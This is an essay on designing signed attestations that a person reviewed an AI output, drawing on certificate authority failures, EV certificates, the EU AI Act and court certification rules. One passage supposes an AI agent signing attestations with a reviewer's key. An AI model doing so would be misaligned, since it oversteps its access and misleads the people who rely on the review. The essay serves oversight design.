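# Attesting human review of AI outputs: lessons from certificate authority failures

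## What a certificate authority vouches for, and what a review attestation would

A review attestation is a signed statement that a person checked a particular AI output. A hospital might attach one to a letter that an AI system drafted, or a bank to an AI-written credit assessment, to tell whoever acts on the document that somebody examined it first. The recipient usually cannot confirm that the review took place and must take the signer's word for it.

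Web browsers have depended on a similar arrangement since the 1990s. A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs statements, called certificates, that identify websites. A browser connecting to a bank relies on a certificate to tell the bank from an impostor. CAs have signed many false certificates. *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem* (2018), a study of the industry's incentives, counted 193 occasions on which a CA issued certificates without authorisation, and four on which hackers broke into a CA. Browser makers responded over the years with rules, audits, public logs and penalties, so anyone who wants to sign claims about human review can look up how each one worked.

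### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a function that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. No one knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the file.

A key pair consists of two mathematically linked values, a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that the holder publishes. To sign a document, the holder's software computes the document's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a digital signature. Anyone who has the document, the signature and the public key can then check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the document since.

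The check does not show who holds the key. A certificate supplies that information in a signed statement that binds a public key to a name for a limited time. For a website, the name is its domain, such as example.org, and the certificate can currently last up to 200 days. That maximum will fall to 47 days in March 2029.

### From the root to the website

A certificate can be trusted only if the key that signed it can be trusted, so browsers follow a chain of signatures. Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues free certificates, publishes its own chain. ISRG Root X1, a self-signed root certificate from 2015, is at the top. Let's Encrypt keeps the root's private key offline, where intruders cannot easily reach it, and leaves the daily signing to intermediate CAs with their own keys. A website with an RSA key (a common type) might have a certificate signed by the intermediate YR1. Root YR signs YR1's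 certificate, and ISRG Root X1 signs Root YR's. The website sends the intermediate certificates along with its own, and the browser checks each signature until it reaches a root it already trusts.

Root YR sits in the middle of that chain because it is new. *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates* (Gable, 2025) describes the ceremony in which Let's Encrypt created Root YR and a sister root in September 2025. Browsers had not yet accepted either root by August 2026. Until they do, they trust Root YR because the older root signed it.

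No calculation can establish that a root deserves trust, so browsers rely on a list of accepted roots. The list comes from a root programme, the team at a browser or operating system maker that decides which CAs its software trusts. For Chrome, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets the conditions of entry, and Google reserves the final decision.

Root programmes share a rulebook, the *Latest Baseline Requirements*, first adopted in 2011 by the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association of CAs and software makers. The rules are binding only when a root programme enforces them, as Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, do. Each CA must have independent audits that cover consecutive periods of at most a year, with no gaps, and must publish each report within three months. Every quarter it must also check a random sample of at least 3% of its own recent certificates.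 The published reports give outsiders only a limited view of which controls the auditor tested and how, according to Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (PKI, or public key infrastructure, is the system of keys, certificates and CAs).

Under the Baseline Requirements, a CA warrants that it had a procedure for verifying that the applicant controlled the domain, that it followed the procedure, and that it described the procedure accurately. This is a narrower promise than "this is the real website". A CA can keep it even when it issues a certificate to a dishonest shop, provided the shop controls the domain.

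The procedure is mostly mechanical. In a typical version, the CA gives the applicant a long random value, the applicant places it on the website or in the domain's records, and the CA's computers check for it from more than one point on the internet. Google's policy recommends that routine issuance involve no human input, apart from checks on identity or business documents. CAs have been able to improve by taking people out of the process, which an attester of human review cannot do.

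### A sample attestation

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft the letters that go to a patient's family doctor after a stay. A pharmacist checks the medicines before each letter leaves. The attestation might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the output | SHA-256 hash of the final letter | Ties the statement to one exact text; a later change to a dose breaks the match |
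| Reviewer | Hospital pharmacist, with registration number | Names the person whose check the hospital attests |
| Attester | The hospital | Names the organisation that vouches for the pharmacist and answers for the statement |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:32 UTC, countersigned by an outside timestamp service | Makes backdating difficult |
| Scope of the check | Compared every medicine and dose with the prescribing record; did not check the diagnosis | Limits what the doctor may conclude |
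| Signature | Made with the pharmacist's private key, under a certificate from the hospital | Protects all the other fields against alteration |

The hospital plays roughly the role of a CA, since it binds a key to a person. The family doctor is the relying party, meaning whoever acts on a certificate or attestation without being able to check the facts behind it. But the hospital also vouches that the pharmacist did mental work on this letter, which has no counterpart in a website's certificate.

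### From a valid signature to a sound output

The doctor's software reports that the signature is valid. Before relying on the doses, the doctor has to infer the following, each step leaning on the one before:

1. The signing key was under control, and nobody else had a copy.
2. The pharmacist named in the attestation used it, and not a colleague or a program with the same access.
3. The pharmacist was present when the signature was made.
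4. The pharmacist examined the letter.
5. The pharmacist was competent to find the kind of error it might contain.
6. The letter is sound, within the stated scope.

Cryptography supports the first step, with help from hardware that keeps the key from being extracted, and protects the integrity of the record, but it doesn't support the remaining steps. C2PA, a coalition that writes provenance standards for digital media, states in its specification that a well-formed signature shows that the signer had access to the key. The signature shows who the signer was only if a single party can use that key, and the signer may be a device or a piece of software.

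Confirming someone's identity at login does not show that they were present for everything done afterward. In *Ten Risks of PKI*, Ellison and Schneier (2000) described an office worker who unlocks a computer with a smart card in the morning and stays logged in all day. When the worker leaves the desk, any passer-by can act under that name. They also objected to laws that held people responsible for whatever their key signed, even if someone else was at the keyboard or a virus did it. A pharmacist who logs in once and then approves two hundred letters faces the same problem, and now an AI agent working on the same machine could also act under the pharmacist's name.

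Standards bodies say their standards do not help with the later steps. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a web standard for signed claims about people and things, warns that a credential can pass verification and still contain false claims.

How much depends on the fourth step is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the share of draft letters with a wrong dose, *r* the share that the pharmacist really examines, and *c* the chance that an examination catches a wrong dose. Assume that the pharmacist signs everything except the letters in which they have caught an error, and that they pick which letters to examine without regard to their quality. The share of signed letters that are still wrong is then

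*p*(1 − *rc*) / (1 − *prc*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10% and *c* is 80%. If the pharmacist examines every letter, about 2% of the signed letters contain a wrong dose. If they examine half, about 6% do. If they examine none, 10% do, the same as with no reviewer. The signatures are equally valid in all three cases, and the doctor cannot tell which case applies.

### Who can notice a falsehood

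The comparison with CAs is weakest here. Suppose a CA signs a certificate for example.org and gives it to a stranger. This is mis-issuance, which means signing a certificate that breaks the rules or states something false. The victim is the owner of example.org, who knows which certificates they requested and can recognise the false one if they are shown it.

The public logs that now record website certificates depend on this. According to *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification from the IETF, which writes internet standards, the logs rely on interested parties, such as domain owners, to watch for mis-issued certificates and take action, because the logs do not detect them. Owners have good reason to watch, because choosing a careful CA does not protect them. Most CAs can sign for any website, as *TrustBase* (O'Neill, Heidbrink and colleagues, 2016) pointed out, so the system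 is only as secure as its least secure CA. The intruder who broke into the CA DigiNotar in 2011 made a certificate for Gmail, which was not a DigiNotar customer. Even with the logs, an owner may not look in time, and the CA may refuse to revoke the certificate, that is, to declare it invalid before it expires.

A false claim of review has no such witness. If the pharmacist signs without reading, the letter looks the same as it would after a careful check. Neither the patient, who bears the risk, nor the family doctor knows whether the pharmacist read it. A wrong dose discovered later proves little, since careful reviewers miss errors too. If the AI system got the dose right, nobody will have a reason to ask whether the pharmacist checked it. The hospital could have a second pharmacist repeat the check, but that would produce evidence about the letter, and only weak evidence about whether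 the first pharmacist read it.

A public log should still help against impersonation of reviewers. If someone else used the pharmacist's key, the pharmacist could find an attestation they never made and object to it, much as a domain owner would. The log helps far less when the reviewer makes the false claim.

The relying party has little bargaining power in either setting. *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem* found that web users depend on CAs they neither choose nor pay, so they have no leverage when a CA misbehaves. Domain owners at least have some leverage over the CA they buy from. The family doctor in the example did not choose the hospital's attestation scheme and cannot switch to another. Here, the organisation that wants the letter sent also vouches for the check.

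### The case for reusing signature infrastructure

There is still a serious case for building records of AI oversight on the tools that CAs and similar bodies already run. Sokolov (2026), an engineer at the Estonian university TalTech and the company Zetes, argues in the draft *Cryptographic Provenance for AI Outputs* that organisations can meet a substantial part of their duties under the EU AI Act with signatures, timestamps and revocation services that European law already regulates.

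Part of the appeal is that EU law gives qualified signatures and timestamps, which come from audited providers, legal effect in every member state, so a hospital in one country would not have to persuade a court in another that its records count. Many people also have the equipment already; in Estonia, nearly every adult holds a qualified certificate on an identity card or phone. The technical problems are largely solved too. Sokolov's format ties together the hashes of an AI system's input and output, the model's version, the policy in force and the time. It also stores proof that the signing certificate was valid at that moment, so that somebody can verify the package offline later. Sokolov expects that the parties to a dispute would no longer argue about whether an action took place and could focus on which policy applied.

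These are gains for human review too. The hospital could not replace the letter after approval without breaking the match, or backdate the approval without detection. A false statement would have a name attached, and someone could question that person.

Sokolov does not claim that this amounts to oversight. The draft treats the Act's human oversight duty as "adjacent" to what signatures can do, and concedes that a signed approval is not thereby "informed, deliberate, or non-rubberstamped". Its threat model covers outsiders who tamper with a record, substitute another or falsify its time, but not anyone who controls the decision about what gets signed. That party is the main concern for review attestations, because a rubber stamp, an approval given with no real examination, comes from someone authorized to use the key.

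The published format would also need changes before it could carry the sample attestation above. It has fields for the deploying organisation and, optionally, for an AI agent, but none for a human reviewer or for the scope of the check. A free-form metadata section could hold both, but the signature does not cover that section, so anyone could change the reviewer's name without invalidating the signature. A scheme that borrows the design should put the reviewer and the scope inside the signed part.

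Sokolov's target for producing a signed package is under 200 milliseconds in the ordinary mode. This is a design goal, not a measurement, but it is plausible. Signing would take the same fraction of a second whether the pharmacist spent ten minutes on the letter or none. The review takes most of the effort in an attestation but leaves no cryptographic trace.

### Fraud, negligence and checkbox verification

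An attestation of review can fail in ways that call for different remedies, and it helps to have separate names for them.

Fraud is a knowingly false claim. For example, the pharmacist signs that they compared the doses, knowing they did not, or a manager signs with the pharmacist's key to clear a backlog. Penalties can deter fraud because it is a choice, but only if someone is likely to find out.

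Negligence is a careless check. The pharmacist opens the letter, reads it too fast at the end of a shift and misses a decimal point, but believes what they signed. Giving them fewer letters to check may do more good than threatening harsher punishment.

In checkbox verification, the reviewer completes the form without doing the review. The pharmacist opens the prescribing record because the software requires it, ticks "doses compared", and moves on to the next letter without comparing anything. Promises about procedure, like those CAs make, are especially vulnerable to this failure, because an auditor who checks whether the attester followed its procedure will find every required step recorded. Preventing it requires changing the form or testing the reviewer in a way they can't pass by ticking boxes.

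The borders are not sharp. Someone who ticks boxes out of habit may sincerely believe that is the job, particularly if colleagues do the same and nobody has complained. If they realise the ticks are untrue and keep signing, they are committing fraud.

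## Wording the claim so that it can be checked

An auditor can check the claim "every dose matches the prescribing record", because one wrong dose would disprove it, but can do very little with "reviewed by a pharmacist". Certificate authorities have sold claims of different strengths for years, and the most expensive kind turned out to be worth much less than its buyers and sellers thought.

### Extended validation and the second Stripe, Inc

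Web certificates come in three grades. According to *Validation levels in CertCentral*, a customer guide from the CA DigiCert, domain validation confirms only that the requester controls the domain. Organisation validation also confirms that the organisation named in the certificate legally exists.

For extended validation (EV), the CA also confirms the organisation's business address and phone number and the authority of the person placing the order (*Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?*, a 2019 article from the PKI Consortium, a CA trade group). This can take days or weeks, and the customer pays extra for it. Until 2019, Chrome and Firefox displayed the company's name next to the web address on sites with EV certificates.

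The CA/Browser Forum's guidelines for EV certificates define the claim narrowly. A certificate gives "reasonable assurance" that a specific legal entity controls the website, and identifies that entity by name, address, place of incorporation and registration number. It gives no assurance that the entity is honest, obeys the law, is doing business or is safe to deal with. But the same guidelines say that one purpose of EV is to help against phishing (fake websites that steal passwords and card numbers), and the PKI Consortium wrote that the browser display assured users that a site was "likely to be safe from phishing". Buyers could easily believe they were paying for this broader assurance of safety.

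In 2017 the blogger Ian Carroll showed how much the two promises differed. Stripe, the well-known payments company, is incorporated in Delaware. Carroll registered another "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and bought an EV certificate for it from the CA Comodo. Registering the company cost $100 and the certificate cost $77, according to Willison's *12th December 2017* (2017). Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes Carroll as saying he spent less than an hour on the whole process. Safari then showed the company name in place of the web address, so a fraudster using the same trick would not have needed a convincing domain.

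Comodo revoked Carroll's certificate some months later, although everything in it was true. Another CA, GoDaddy, then issued a certificate to the same Kentucky company, but revoked it within a day of a complaint by Hardeman (2018) in *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*, a thread on Mozilla's security mailing list. Wayne Thayer of Mozilla defended the revocations, pointing out that CAs must revoke a certificate if they find its information "inaccurate or misleading". Others in the thread asked what was misleading about the correct name of a real company. Hardeman answered that an ordinary internet user who sees "Stripe" expects the payments company. Comodo, later renamed Sectigo, eventually apologised in *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate* (Sectigo, 2018) for its revocation, which it called an error because Carroll had made no known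 attempt to deceive anyone with the certificate.

The certificate gave the state of incorporation and a registration number, which were enough to tell the two companies apart, but browsers showed only the name and, in some cases, the country. A review attestation could mislead in the same way, even if it is true. If the signed statement reads "medicines checked, diagnosis not checked" and the doctor's software shortens it to a green "Reviewed" badge, the doctor will think the diagnosis was checked too. The scope of the check has to appear wherever the attestation does.

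### Whether anyone acted on the claim

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people used the EV display. The researchers, all at Google, hid it from 1% of people on Chrome's standard release for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of browsers. If people relied on the company name in the display, some should have hesitated when it disappeared.

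People behaved much the same with or without the EV display. The form submission rate on EV pages was about 43.5% in both cases, and people accepted Chrome's offer to fill in a saved credit card about equally often. Those who saw the display opened the information panel behind it more often, on 0.25% of page loads instead of 0.02%, but some of those clicks may have been accidents. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run, only one of the 20 most visited EV sites showed a statistically significant drop in visits.

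They also showed 1,242 people in the US and UK a login page for PayPal or HSBC, in some cases with the wrong country code beside the company's name. No more than 8% of any group mentioned the code. One person who noticed Mexico's code on a PayPal page added that "it seems legit".

Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the field experiment imitated a fake site that looked right in every other respect, so it did not test whether someone already suspicious of an odd web address would look for the company name and leave if it was missing. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, conceded that no single study was conclusive, but judged that the research as a whole justified a change. In autumn 2019 Chrome moved the company name into a panel that people had to click to open, and Firefox did the same. According to Mozilla's *Improved Security and Privacy Indicators in Firefox 70* (2019),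 one of the biggest drawbacks of the old display was that it helped only if a user noticed it was missing on a malicious site.

The PKI Consortium objected that EV sites were much safer than others. In one study it cited, EV certificates made up 7% of the certificates on harmless sites but only 0.4% of those on phishing sites. In another, none of 3,494 encrypted phishing sites had an EV certificate. These figures show that phishers seldom bought EV certificates, but not that the display protected anyone, because a phisher who can fool people with a free domain-validated certificate has no reason to pay for a better one. The consortium argued more convincingly that a verified identity helps the police pursue a fraudster. The certificate still contains that identity, so this benefit did not end with the display.

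A hospital could end up like an EV customer, paying for careful statements that change nobody's behaviour. A family doctor who receives dozens of letters a day is unlikely to notice that one lacks a line about review. The hospital's software could detect the missing line and block the letter. If a letter without an attestation still gets through, the doctor should see a warning. This fits the advice of Thompson and colleagues that warnings that interrupt people are more promising than reassuring symbols. The detailed wording can then be written for auditors, who have time to test it.

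### Article 14: the ability to oversee

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

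Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about what people are able to do, and for most systems nobody has to declare that they examined a particular output. A regulator could show that a provider had broken the rule by pointing to an interface with no way to override a decision. It would be much harder to use the rule against an official who could override decisions but approved every one unread.

The EU AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in camera footage. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If someone claims to have done this, a record with only one reviewer, or with two approvals from the same login, could prove the claim false.

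Article 14 does not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Article 50(4): review as a reason to leave off a label

Article 50(4) of the Act comes closer to an attestation of review. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The Act's transparency rules, which include this one, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Breaking them can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as the law firm Faegre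 Drinker (2026) notes.

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as "deliberate examination of the substance" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Reviewers must at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated checks, cursory approval and the mere existence of an editorial policy do not count.

An outsider could test some of these conditions much more easily than others. The publisher must make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, so anyone can check that in a minute. A substantive AI edit after the editor's approval cancels the exemption, and comparing the approved text with the published one would reveal it, if the publisher kept the approved text. Deliberate examination is harder to test because an error found later does not prove that nobody looked, as the pharmacist's letter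 showed.

The claim is also hard to check because the publisher makes it by leaving a label off. A reader who sees no label cannot tell whether a person wrote the article, an editor checked AI text, or nobody checked it. Mozilla had the same difficulty with EV, which relied on people noticing that something was missing. Article 50(2) of the Act may help regulators. It requires AI providers to put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate, and Faegre Drinker gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market by August. If a regulator finds a surviving mark in an unlabelled article, it has grounds to ask the publisher for evidence of the review.

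Publishers can also follow a voluntary code of practice. According to the law firm Reed Smith, EU authorities have formally assessed the code as adequate for demonstrating compliance. Signing a code is better evidence of a publisher's general procedures than of what an editor did with one article.

### Certificates from lawyers

After lawyers filed briefs citing cases that AI systems had invented, some US judges began to require certificates about AI use. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, told lawyers to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft filings or that a human would check any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or traditional legal databases.

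Starr's order named the sources for the check, so an opponent could look up a citation there and find that the case did not exist. Its weakness was that lawyers had to file the certificate when they first appeared in a case, so they were promising to check documents they had not yet written. A certificate attached to each filing would instead state that the check had already been done, which would be either true or false when the lawyer signed it.

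*Disclaimer* (Franzella, 2025) offers model wordings for lawyers who must disclose AI use or choose to do so. In one, the lawyer has "carefully reviewed" the AI-generated material and certifies that it is correct "to the best of my knowledge". Proving this certification false would require evidence of what the lawyer knew. Another cites a "thorough review and verification" by at least one qualified person but does not name the person or the sources they used, so an opponent has little to test.

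Franzella also suggests disclosing AI use in an email signature, so that the disclosure appears automatically. That works for a warning that AI may have helped write the message. But a statement that a human reviewed the message should never be automatic, because it would also appear on messages nobody had reviewed.

Franzella reports that some critics consider all such rules unnecessary because lawyers are already responsible for whatever they file. This is a good argument against the vague certificates. A promise of careful review adds little to lawyers' existing duties, and judges can already sanction them for false citations. A certificate that specifies the check does add something, because the lawyer then knows exactly what to do before signing.

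Courts also differ from most attestation schemes in that an opponent has a reason to look for mistakes. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes the case of Arbuckle v Tanner, in which AI-generated court transcripts appeared under a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber, who had not certified any of the transcripts. The lawyers needed a second source because rereading the false transcripts would not have been enough, and a good attestation records where an auditor can find one.

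### Four wordings for a benefits letter

Suppose a city office uses AI to draft letters about housing benefit. Article 50(4) does not apply to these letters because the European Commission does not count private correspondence as published text. The office therefore has to choose its own wording.

In this invented scheme, the benefit is €700 a month, less 50 cents for every euro of take-home pay above €600. A claimant's payslip shows €1,150 before tax and €1,000 after. The AI system uses the before-tax figure and drafts a letter awarding €425 instead of the correct €500.

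The letter has 400 words and nine figures. The time estimates are based on a caseworker who reads 200 words a minute and needs 40 seconds to find each figure in the file and compare it with the letter. The estimate for the last wording in the table, which covers four items, also includes 80 seconds to recalculate the award and a minute to write down the result.

| Wording | What an auditor can test | Time per letter | Time per 1,000 letters |
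|---|---|---|---|
| "A human was involved" | Whether any employee handled the letter | 5 seconds | 1.4 hours |
| "I read all of it" | Whether the letter was open long enough for someone to read it | 2 minutes | 33 hours |
| "I checked every figure against the file" | Whether the caseworker opened the file, and whether the figures match | 6 minutes | 100 hours |
| "I checked these items and found these faults" | Whether the listed items are right, and whether the reported faults were in the draft | 5 minutes | 83 hours |

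"A human was involved" is true if somebody pressed the send button, and probably only proof that the whole process ran unattended could refute it. Hopkins, who works in the UK public sector, has the same complaint about risk registers that list "human review" as a safeguard. The phrase doesn't specify what the reviewer could see, what they had to verify, or whether their approval stayed attached to the right version. In one Florida case, a lawyer's uncorrected draft reached the court despite the review.

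An auditor can sometimes disprove "I read all of it". If the 400-word letter was on the caseworker's screen for eight seconds, they did not read all of it. Two minutes on the screen is much weaker evidence that they did, since they may have been on the phone. Reading catches some problems that a check of the figures would miss, such as a rude sentence or a paragraph about somebody else. But it would not catch the wrong award, because that error only shows when the letter is compared with the payslip.

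A caseworker can truthfully say "I checked every figure against the file" only after comparing the figures with documents such as the payslip. If the office's system records who opens each file, an auditor can show the statement is false when the caseworker never opened this one. The auditor can also repeat the comparison. A single mismatch would disprove the stronger claim "Every figure matches the file", whatever the caseworker did or believed, but it would not prove that the caseworker failed to check every figure.

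An honest and careful caseworker could attest that every figure in an award letter matches the file and still send the wrong award. Suppose the draft gives the claimant's pay as €1,150. That figure is in the file, but it is pay before tax, and the award depends on pay after tax. "The file" is therefore too loose a description of the source. The claim also covers only the figures that are in the letter, so it could be true even if the AI system left out the deadline for an appeal.

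With the last wording, the caseworker might write: "I checked take-home pay, the full benefit rate, the start date and the appeal deadline, and recalculated the award. The draft used pay before tax. I corrected the award from €425 to €500." If the office has kept the AI system's draft and the final letter, an auditor can confirm that the fault existed and that the correction was right. A caseworker who had not looked at the draft would have struggled to invent that fault. Checking only some items takes less work than checking every figure, but the office has to choose the items that do the most harm when they are wrong, and say that nobody checked the rest.

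Most letters will presumably have no faults in the listed items. For a single letter, an attestation that reports none is then as easy to fake as the others, but faking becomes harder over many letters. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain such a fault, which the office can estimate by having someone else recheck a random sample, and that a careful caseworker catches 80% of them. That caseworker should report a fault in about 8% of letters. If the faults are independent, the chance of reporting none in 50 letters is 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5%. A caseworker who reports none in 200 has almost certainly not been checking that carefully.

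This test gets weaker as the AI system gets better. If only 1% of drafts contain a fault, a careful caseworker has a 67% chance of finding nothing in 50 letters, and the auditor would need about 520 letters to be equally suspicious. Caseworkers who know about the test could also pad their reports with trivial faults, so the auditor has to check whether the reported faults mattered.

A caseworker could also ask another AI system to find the faults, then copy its answer into the attestation. The award might well be correct and the reported fault real, but the auditor could not tell from the wording that the caseworker had never opened the payslip.

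## Deciding who may sign, and proving that a person did

The city office at least hired the caseworker who copies another AI system's answer. CAs, by contrast, have often let outside companies check applicants for them, and two of the industry's best-known failures began that way.

### Comodo's resellers

In 2011 the CA Comodo sold certificates through resellers and let some of them check the applicants. On 15 March an intruder broke into one reseller's account and created a new user name and password. According to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), the intruder seemed to have a list of targets ready and quickly ordered nine certificates, including some for Gmail, Yahoo and Skype. Comodo's system issued them because the orders came from a trusted account.

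An internal check at Comodo caught the attack almost immediately, and Comodo revoked all nine certificates. According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), Comodo had signed them directly with a root key, which left browser makers few other ways to contain the damage. If each reseller had had its own intermediate CA, a browser could have blocked the intermediate involved without affecting Comodo's other customers. Mozilla asked Comodo to make this change, and meanwhile wrote the serial numbers of the false certificates into Firefox.

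After an earlier incident with a reseller, Comodo had added its own check of domain control to what it called the vast majority of resellers' orders. Markham (2011), writing at Mozilla, put the share at 91% in *Responses from Comodo*. The intruder claimed to have broken into three resellers before finding one that could still issue certificates without that check. After the break-in, Comodo took over all the checking.

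### Symantec's partners

Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, let four outside companies check applicants and issue certificates under its name. One was CrossCert, in South Korea. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer searched public certificate logs for words such as "test" and found about 270 suspicious certificates. Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert.

Symantec's written defence, *Issue T*, describes safeguards that would look respectable in any attestation scheme. CrossCert's staff had step-by-step instructions, took training and passed yearly exams. Software flagged risky requests, and a trained person had to clear each flag before CrossCert could issue the certificate. The software flagged these certificates, but CrossCert's managers wanted them for testing and authorised staff to override the flags, which they did. Most flags were false alarms, so staff were used to clearing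 them. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, nobody at Symantec routinely reviewed the overrides.

Symantec relied on outside audits to check whether its partners followed the rules. It argued that CrossCert's latest audit could not have caught the 127 certificates, because CrossCert had issued all of them either years before the audited period or after it. But to save money, CrossCert had also shortened the list of issuing CAs that the auditor would sample, and the auditor's report did not mention this. Another partner, Certisur, had never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements. At a third, Certsuperior, an audit found poorly trained people issuing certificates on an insecure network. Symantec admitted that it and its own auditor, KPMG, had failed to notice that some required audits were missing.

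In March 2017 Google wrote that the number of mis-issued certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. According to TechTarget, Symantec replied that the larger figure was untrue. Symantec had confirmed faults in 127 certificates, while its partners had approved more than 30,000 whose checks were now in doubt, including over 10,000 approved by CrossCert. The larger figure is more useful to a relying party because it covers every certificate that might be false.

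Symantec opposed revoking all the certificates, arguing that this would disrupt customers and was justified only by clear security risks. It promised to check CrossCert's customers again from scratch. For the other three partners, it planned to review the records of their past checks, which Mozilla thought might also be unreliable. A CA can at least repeat a domain check years later. A hospital that stops trusting a reviewer can have someone else read the old letters, but it can't establish which ones the first reviewer read.

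Google no longer trusted Symantec, partly because of an earlier incident in 2015 that involved unauthorised test certificates. But an immediate ban would have broken a large part of the web. Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015. Google first proposed accepting shorter and shorter lifetimes for Symantec's certificates. After months of debate, it settled on the schedule in Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017):

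| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | New certificates must come from systems that another company runs |
| April 2018 (Chrome 66) | Chrome rejects Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 |
| October 2018 (Chrome 70) | Chrome rejects nearly everything from Symantec's old systems |

Mozilla planned similar dates for Firefox. In August 2017, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert instead of rebuilding its systems. The price was about $950 million and a stake of roughly 30% in DigiCert.

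### Tightening the domain check

After the Comodo attack, Mozilla considered requiring CAs to always check domain control themselves (*CA/Comodo Misissuance Response*). The Baseline Requirements now include this rule, though a CA may still delegate other checks, such as confirming a company's address.

The Baseline Requirements also contain a closed list of ways to check domain control. Early versions let a CA use any other method that it considered equally reliable, but the CA/Browser Forum had ended this by late 2017. With a closed list, outsiders can study every method and the Forum can retire the weak ones. For example, some CAs used to email the contact listed in a domain's public registration record. In 2015 Symantec's software turned out to misread addresses that contained a plus or equals sign, so in rare cases a stranger could have received the email and approved a certificate. Symantec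 fixed the fault within a week. In 2025 the Forum retired the methods that relied on contacting people listed in those records.

Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) lets a domain owner publish a record naming the CAs that may issue certificates for the domain. Since 2017, every CA has had to look for this record before issuing a certificate. If the CA finds no record for www.example.com, it checks example.com and then .com. If none of them has a record, any CA may issue the certificate.

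CAA adoption started slowly. In *An Empirical Survey on the Early Adoption of DNS Certification Authority Authorization*, Ruohonen (2018) found records for about 1.6% of the million most popular domains. More than half of those were addresses on Google's blogging service, most of which had inherited a record from a parent domain.

The records are also easy to get wrong. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (Fotouhi Tehrani, Hiesgen and colleagues, 2024) examined 4.6 million certificates over two weeks in June 2024. Two domain owners had typed "isssue" instead of "issue", which removed every restriction they meant to impose. Other owners may have authorised more CAs than they realised, because several CAs can accept the same name in a record. At least eight organisations in the data accepted records that named sectigo.com. For about 777,000 of the 5.8 million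 domain names, the record that applied came from a part of the domain system that the owner might not control.

Very few certificates appeared to break the domain owner's rules, and Fotouhi Tehrani and colleagues suspect that in those cases the owner had changed the CAA record after the CA checked it. They could not be sure, because the records have no dates and usually no signatures, and a CA may rely on a copy up to eight hours old. An outsider therefore cannot reliably audit whether a CA obeyed the record. CAA also cannot stop a CA from ignoring the record.

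Multi-perspective corroboration protects the domain check against a different attack. The networks that make up the internet announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and they often accept these announcements without verifying them. An attacker can announce a false route that diverts the CA's traffic to the attacker's own server. The CA then finds its random value on that server and concludes that the attacker controls the domain.

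A false route often misleads only part of the internet, so the CA repeats the check from distant locations and compares the answers. Since September 2025, the Baseline Requirements have forbidden a CA to issue the certificate if too many locations disagree. A CA currently needs at least four remote locations, and will need at least five from 15 December 2026. If it uses four or five, only one may disagree. This makes the attack harder, but an attacker who has taken over the website itself will still pass the check from every location.

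### Admitting reviewers

Suppose the hospital has too few pharmacists and hires an outside firm to check its letters. The firm would be in much the same position as CrossCert. If the hospital pays per letter, the firm's managers will be tempted to tell reviewers to hurry. Training may not help, since CrossCert's staff had passed their exams. The hospital also couldn't take the checking back within days, as Comodo did, because it doesn't have enough pharmacists.

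To keep control of who may sign, the hospital, not the firm, should check each reviewer's identity and issue their certificate. Each attestation should name the firm, so that the hospital can reject one firm's work without rejecting everyone's. Symantec's certificates, by contrast, did not identify the partner that had approved them. The hospital should also see every case in which a reviewer dismissed a software warning, and who told them to.

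Shared logins undermine all this. If five people on a ward use one account, the name in the attestation doesn't reliably identify who signed. The Comodo intruder's first step also suggests that an account that can sign attestations should never be able to create another one.

In September 2011, Mozilla asked CAs to confirm that every account able to issue certificates required more than one form of login, such as a password and a physical device (Mozilla, 2011). This stops someone who has stolen only the password, but a participant on Mozilla's mailing list called it "snake oil" unless a person approves each request by hand. Without that approval, an intruder who controls the computer can wait until the device is connected and send requests through it.

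The same objection applies to AI agents, which can sign with any key they can access. Agents should have their own keys, under certificates that identify the holder as software. The attester should also know which programs can access a reviewer's key. Comodo learned that the reseller had written a program called TrustDLL.dll only from the account the intruder published after the 2011 attack.

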